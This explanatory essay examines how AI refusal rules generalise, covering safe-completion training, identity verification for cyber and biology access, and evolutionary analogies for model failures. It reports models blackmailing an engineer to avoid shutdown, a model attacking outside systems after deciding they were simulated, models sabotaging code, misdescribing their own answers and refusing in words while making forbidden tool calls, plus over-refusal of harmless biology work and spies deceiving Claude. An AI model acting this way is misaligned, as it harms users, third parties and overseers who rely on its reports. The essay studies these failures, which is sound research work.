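Many rules fit the same examples of refusal, so a model may learn to refuse requests that contain certain words instead of requests with harmful purposes. Explaining the reason for the intended rule might help the model learn it.

Anthropic has tried this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values and conduct the company intends for Claude and is used in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind such documents. Before the usual training on examples of good behaviour, they trained models on artificial documents that discussed the rules. Two models then trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents had described.

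*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a failure that Anthropic had reported the year before, in which models in invented scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and the rate fell to 3% when the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them.

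A second result is better evidence about unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which an AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in scenarios where the model itself faced the dilemma. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of data that closely resembled the test. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about a well-behaved AI, also reduced such misconduct by more than a factor of three, although this material was unrelated to the test scenarios.

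These tests measure under-triggering in situations that training did not cover. They don't measure over-triggering, because a model that refused every task would commit no blackmail and pass. In principle, training a model on the reasons for its rules should also reduce refusals caused by harmless wording, since the danger of nerve agents is not a reason to refuse to define sarin.

Training a model on the reasons for its rules is a less promising remedy when the model explains away signs of danger, because a model that can reason about a rule's purpose can also construct a reason why the rule doesn't apply. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and released Claude Mythos 5 later that year, but the model still attacked outside systems after arguing that they were simulated.

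### Answering in part

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 so that it could respond to a doubtful request with something between a refusal and a full answer. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to choose between answering and refusing. It gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a request for the same details was worded in a more threatening way.

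The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. During training, one score $s$ measures how well an answer complies with the safety rules, and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A dangerous answer receives no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal receives little because it is not very helpful. Suppose a partial answer and a bare refusal are both completely safe, but the answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and the refusal scores 0.1. The model then receives six times as much reward for the partial answer. Explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative also increases the reward.

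The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. People who had not seen OpenAI's rules judged pairs of answers to requests about illegal activity. The last two columns of the table exclude ties.

| Comparison | Safe answers: refusal training | Safe answers: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
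|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Mistakes also became less serious. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, safe completion made answers to such requests more helpful without making them less safe.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the automated graders measured it. They gave a bare refusal the lowest of four scores and added a point for safety advice, so a model could raise its score on malicious requests just by refusing more informatively. But the human judges also preferred the new answers, and for an honest user a partial answer is usually better than none.

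Safe completion mainly reduces the harm that the threshold rule assigns to each kind of error. A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets part of an answer, and a miss does less harm if the answer leaves out the dangerous details. Judging a draft answer may also improve discriminability, because the draft shows what the user would receive. The method therefore helps with over-triggering and, to some extent, response mismatch, but it does not help a model that fails to recognise the danger at all.

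*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, at only 0.56 out of 1; the average was 0.42. Each ambiguous request also came in five wordings. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of cases, none safely in 21%, and only some safely in 25%.

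Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the answers, judged 58% of general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and only 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. These figures show that leaving out the instructions often isn't enough to make an answer safe, perhaps because a general answer can still reveal a weak point that someone could exploit. They don't show that being vague makes an answer more dangerous, since models may give general answers mainly to the riskier requests.

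Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often said it should limit its answer or refuse, although it had done neither. This resembles the behavior of the models that refuse in words and then make a forbidden tool call. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grader's harm scores for ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

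Safe completion has transferred poorly to images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read both images and text. The GPT-5 models gave safe completions in 7.9% of cases on average, the highest rate of any model family tested.

### Training on a wider range of situations

If a rule fails because a situation is unfamiliar, developers can try training the model on a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a broad set of safety-related environments improved behaviour in situations outside that set. They caution that ordinary chat training may not carry over to new kinds of task that developers add.

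Training on a wider range of cases does not guarantee that a model will get better at telling them apart. The fix for refusal triggers also let more harmful requests through, and Anthropic worried that its exercises in accepting failure had made Mythos 5 lazy. In both cases, reducing one kind of error seems to have increased another.

Tool use is an obvious target for training, since models often make tool calls to carry out requests that they refuse in chat. Gupta and colleagues measured this gap, as did Cartagena and Teixeira, but neither group trained a model to close it. Training only on examples of forbidden calls might teach the model to treat the tools themselves as a sign of danger, which could suppress harmless calls too, as strengthening the refusal signal did. The data would therefore also need many harmless tasks that use the same tools and similar wording.

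Training on a wider range of situations addresses missing cues and can reduce over-triggering, but only in situations that resemble the added ones. The quolls trained to avoid toads, for example, were no better at defending themselves against dingoes. Checking whether the training worked is also getting harder, because newer Claude models often suspect they are being tested.

### Verifying who is asking

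None of these methods can tell a security tester from a spy who sends the same request. The text doesn't contain the evidence that distinguishes them, so a developer has to get it elsewhere.

If the text and the user's identity provide independent evidence, the odds that a request is dangerous are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times L_{\text{text}} \times L_{\text{user}}$$

where each $L$ is a likelihood ratio. For two identical requests, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the same, and no threshold based on the text can treat them differently. Only $L_{\text{user}}$ can separate them.

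Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same working code to exploit a known flaw, 100 of them are attackers, and an identity check would pass 80% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers. These invented figures illustrate the difference between loosening a threshold and adding information.

| Policy | Honest users refused | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Answer half at random | 4,950 | 50 |
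| Answer everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Answer verified users only | 1,980 | 2 |

Loosening the threshold moves a developer down the first three rows, where attackers gain access at the same rate as honest users. Verification admits far fewer attackers for each honest user because honest users are 40 times as likely as attackers to pass the check. This raises the implied discriminability ($d'$) from zero to about 2.9. If the text also provided evidence with a $d'$ of 2, the combined value would be $\sqrt{2^2 + 2.9^2}$, or about 3.5.

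OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request can depend on the user's level of access. When a user asks for working code to demonstrate a published flaw in a web framework, GPT-5.5 by default blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model available only to specialists, carries out that test. Even verified users may not use the models to steal login details or attack other people's systems.

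Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October. Individuals can get the lowest, for defensive work, by showing a government photo ID and describing what they do. Only organisations can apply for the second, which allows authorised break-ins and the development of attack tools. Corporate and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level, which covers tests of power grids and similar systems. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests wrongly refused.

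Biology safeguards have been corrected more slowly. The August classifier update for Claude Fable 5 did not unblock professional work in virology and toxicology, because it could also serve harmful purposes. Anthropic plans to give those users verified access, and its Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology safeguards for approved professionals on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic is also working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants, but its Fable models still block professional biology. OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers and acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

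Verification remedies over-triggering on professional requests, but it doesn't help a student or hobbyist who can't qualify, or stop an agent that wrongly concludes it has permission to attack a company. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so it's unclear how close the programme comes to the invented example. The hardest test would be a determined attacker with forged papers or a stolen account.

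The spies who deceived Claude in 2025 said that they worked for a security firm. Anyone can type that, so it should have counted for little as evidence. A verified identity is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake, but verification also makes an account more valuable to a thief. Both companies therefore ask for login methods that resist phishing, and Anthropic will extend that requirement to its lowest level on 15 December 2026.

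## Whether lessons from evolution carry over to trained models

The comparison between animals and AI models rests on an argument in four steps, the last of which is its conclusion:

1. Selection and training both reward behaviour in a limited set of situations.
2. Both can therefore install rules tied to cues that merely went with danger.
3. Such rules fail when the cue and the danger come apart.
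4. So the failures of animals are a guide to the failures of models.

Writers on AI safety usually draw a broader conclusion from similar premises. They point out that evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet many people choose not to have children, and they infer that a powerful AI might not share its developers' goals. The comparison with evolution could fail for goals and still hold for simple rules about danger, so the two claims need separate tests.

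### The case for the comparison

Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* that organisms carry out the behaviours that helped their ancestors and do not aim at reproduction itself. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to scarce and important foods. In rich countries, where calories are now plentiful, the same taste leads people to ice cream. Anyone who set out to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a different screw, because its purpose exists only in the designer's mind. Similarly, a turtle hatchling's rule of crawling toward brightness contains no reference to the sea.

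*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) applies a similar idea to AI. In one of its examples, an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A reward for reaching anything red would have given the same scores, so the agent could learn to seek either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to either.

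*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ignored it and ran to the end.

The common mechanism is easy to write down. Suppose rule A responds to danger itself and rule B responds to a cue. The average advantage of A over B is

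$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl[R_A(x) - R_B(x)\bigr]$$

where $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ comes up while the rule is forming, and $R$ is the payoff (surviving young for an animal, a training score for a model). Any situation in which both rules lead to the same behaviour adds zero. If the rules never differ, the payoff doesn't favour either, and B may win because it is easier to build or learn.

This reasoning applies equally to genes and to a model's weights, so it supports the claim that limited situations lead to rules tied to cues in both. Xue and colleagues' refusal triggers confirm this directly for language models. But the reasoning doesn't predict which cue a rule will depend on. What genes can easily build may differ greatly from what a neural network easily learns, so knowing that hatchlings follow brightness doesn't help predict which words will make a chatbot refuse.

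In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

### Pope's objections

Much of that scrutiny has come from the AI researcher Quintin Pope. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly argues against the prediction that AI will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but in most species everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans leapt ahead when culture let them pass on some of what they learned. AI developers don't train billions of separate learners and then delete them, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

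Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also argues that the genome corresponds to an AI's training code, and the connections in a brain to an AI's weights. Evolution changes the genome, which only sets up the learning process, while training changes the weights that produce behaviour. Someone who likes ice cream, for example, learned to like it by eating it. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two separately trained systems, and comparing them doesn't show how one trained system behaves in a new setting.

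The objection is strong for human tastes and goals but weaker for many animal rules. Gull chicks from an incubator pecked at a striped red rod without having seen a parent, and captive-born quolls avoided the scent of dingoes they had never met. Evolution in the old environment produced these responses with little learning involved. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) similarly distinguishes the fixed behaviours that evolution gave animals for a long time from the drives it added later. The crayfish that responded to bass only if they had grown up in the wild are a worse match for a trained model, because their response depended partly on experience.

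Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, prefers to compare training to the learning of a single person. In judging how an AI's values will relate to its training, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%, but in a later note moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. On this view, the more useful animal cases are those that involve learning, such as the pigeons that pecked most at a colour they had never been trained on, or the gannets that came to rely on fishing boats.

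Pope also argues that evolution could never have made early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about harm before its safety training begins, so safety training has a suitable concept to attach refusal to. The hatchling lacks this advantage because it can't represent the danger of a hotel car park. But Xue and colleagues' models had also been trained on text about harm, and they still learned to refuse harmless phrases.

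Pope argues that if the mechanism behind the human leap in ability doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. Pope's condition seems right for the leap in ability, where the mechanism differs, but it doesn't rule out the argument about cues, where the mechanism is shared.

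In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) rejects the example itself, arguing that humans are a great success by evolution's own measure because intelligence enormously increased their numbers. This matters for the claim about goals, but a species can flourish even while one of its inherited rules kills many of its members. Selection bias is a more serious problem. Biologists write about traps because something has gone wrong, so a search for traps leaves out most of the inherited rules that kept working after the environment changed. The animal record therefore shows that inherited rules can fail, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that could be applied to models.

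### What developers can do that selection cannot

A misfire may be much shorter-lived in a model than in an animal, because developers choose the training data and can correct a mistake quickly. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's biology classifier within two months, whereas Anton and colleagues estimate that prey need around 200 generations to defend themselves against a new predator.

Speed doesn't prevent the misfire, however, and developers can retrain only against failures they have noticed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud, a year after the first report on models that blackmailed engineers. It is also unclear whether corrections last. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says the company did not test whether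 its improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Developers also choose which models to keep and build on, which is a fairly literal form of selection. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models whose test scores determined how much they contributed to the next generation. When a tenth of the available "beliefs" came from a group that scored well but did harm, harmful beliefs that scored well made up 32% of the final population. The 32% also includes such beliefs from outside that group, so the real growth was probably smaller. Part of the result also follows from the simulation's assumptions, because the harmful group scored as well on average as the beneficial one.

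*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of competing families of AI systems. If people judge behaviour imperfectly, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Both works support the premise that AI development rewards behaviour in a limited set of test situations. Their results follow from assumed numbers, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

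Safety classifiers can also respond to the wrong cue, so the first three steps of the argument apply to them. But developers can replace a classifier without changing the main model, which makes it more like a smoke detector in a house than an instinct in an animal. When Fable 5's classifier blocked a question about mitochondria, the block was not evidence of how Fable 5 itself would have handled the question. Anyone using over-refusal as evidence of a model's own dispositions must therefore exclude the classifier's blocks.

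### Models that know what a rule is for

The most important difference is that a model can learn the purpose of a rule. If that purpose also guides its response, the model won't necessarily fail when the rule's cue no longer reliably signals danger.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents gave the reason that people should be able to afford things, while the other's gave a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Natural selection has no equivalent of these documents, since a turtle inherits its tendency to crawl towards light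 without any explanation of its purpose.

Explaining the reasons for safety policies also made models less likely to reinterpret those policies to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases after training on bare rules. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%. So the worry that a model will use a rule's purpose to argue around the rule may be overstated, at least in these tests.

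### A prediction that could fail

These results suggest that a model may instead act on its understanding of a rule's purpose, with the examples only showing it how. This account differs from the comparison with selection in what it predicts when a few training examples reward the wrong behaviour. The comparison predicts that behaviour will follow those few examples, even if the model can still explain the rule correctly, because only situations in which the rules differ count in the sum above. The alternative account gives no reason to expect this. If a model that understood the rule kept following it despite the conflicting examples, that would be evidence against the comparison.

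Baines, Bostock and colleagues ran nearly this test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). Their models acted as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, acted on the motive from its documents when the two motives conflicted.

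| Documents | No conflicting examples | 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column supports the rival account, since the examples were the same and only the documents differed. The second column supports the comparison with evolution, because the charter model usually chose profit after training on the conflicting examples, even though it could still recite the charter and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. It is less strange than it looks that 2% of the examples had this effect, because the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well and only these 164 pushed the model either way.

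The effect of giving reasons also extended weakly to rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version not trained on documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason.

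If the charter model had behaved as it did because the 164 examples were its best evidence of what its trainers wanted, its stated preference should have changed too, and it did not. This weakens one possible defense of the rival account, that the model behaved sensibly. A better defense is that the experiment was artificial. Baines and colleagues used a short version of the usual training and warn that their methods may not match those of the leading companies.

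Choosing ships is not a safety heuristic either. A direct test would be to teach a model why it should refuse to help make nerve agents, then train it on a small number of examples in which it refuses harmless chemistry questions. If the comparison with animals holds, the model will refuse other harmless chemistry questions much more often while still explaining the rule correctly. If those refusals stayed rare, the animal cases would be a poor guide to models that know the reasons for their rules.

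### Illustration, hypothesis or evidence

People use the comparison with evolution in three ways, and the arguments support them to different degrees.

The evolution analogy illustrates well the narrow point that a rule doesn't contain its own purpose. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that evolution shows a rule and its purpose can diverge, but objects that a vivid analogy can make people think they understand how AI works when they don't. That risk is greatest when the analogy goes beyond the shared mechanism, for example by treating evolution as a designer with intentions.

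The arguments best support using the comparison with evolution as a source of hypotheses. For example, the cue similarity hypothesis suggests testing refusals in little-used languages and in tool calls, and models are indeed less reliable there. Other ideas from biology have fitted models less well. Disuse may explain why some animals lose their fear, but it doesn't explain well why harmless further training weakens a model's refusals. A wrong hypothesis does no harm if researchers test it on models before relying on it.

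The comparison is weak evidence about trained models. The same post likens it to forecasting deaths in a particular war from the average of all past wars, which is pointless once there is direct information about that war. Researchers can now test models directly, and even a modest experiment on a model is better evidence about models than a very good one on animals. The animal cases are still slightly useful where nobody has run the experiment, such as on whether alarming wording might act as a supernormal cue, but they only give a reason to think the failure is possible.
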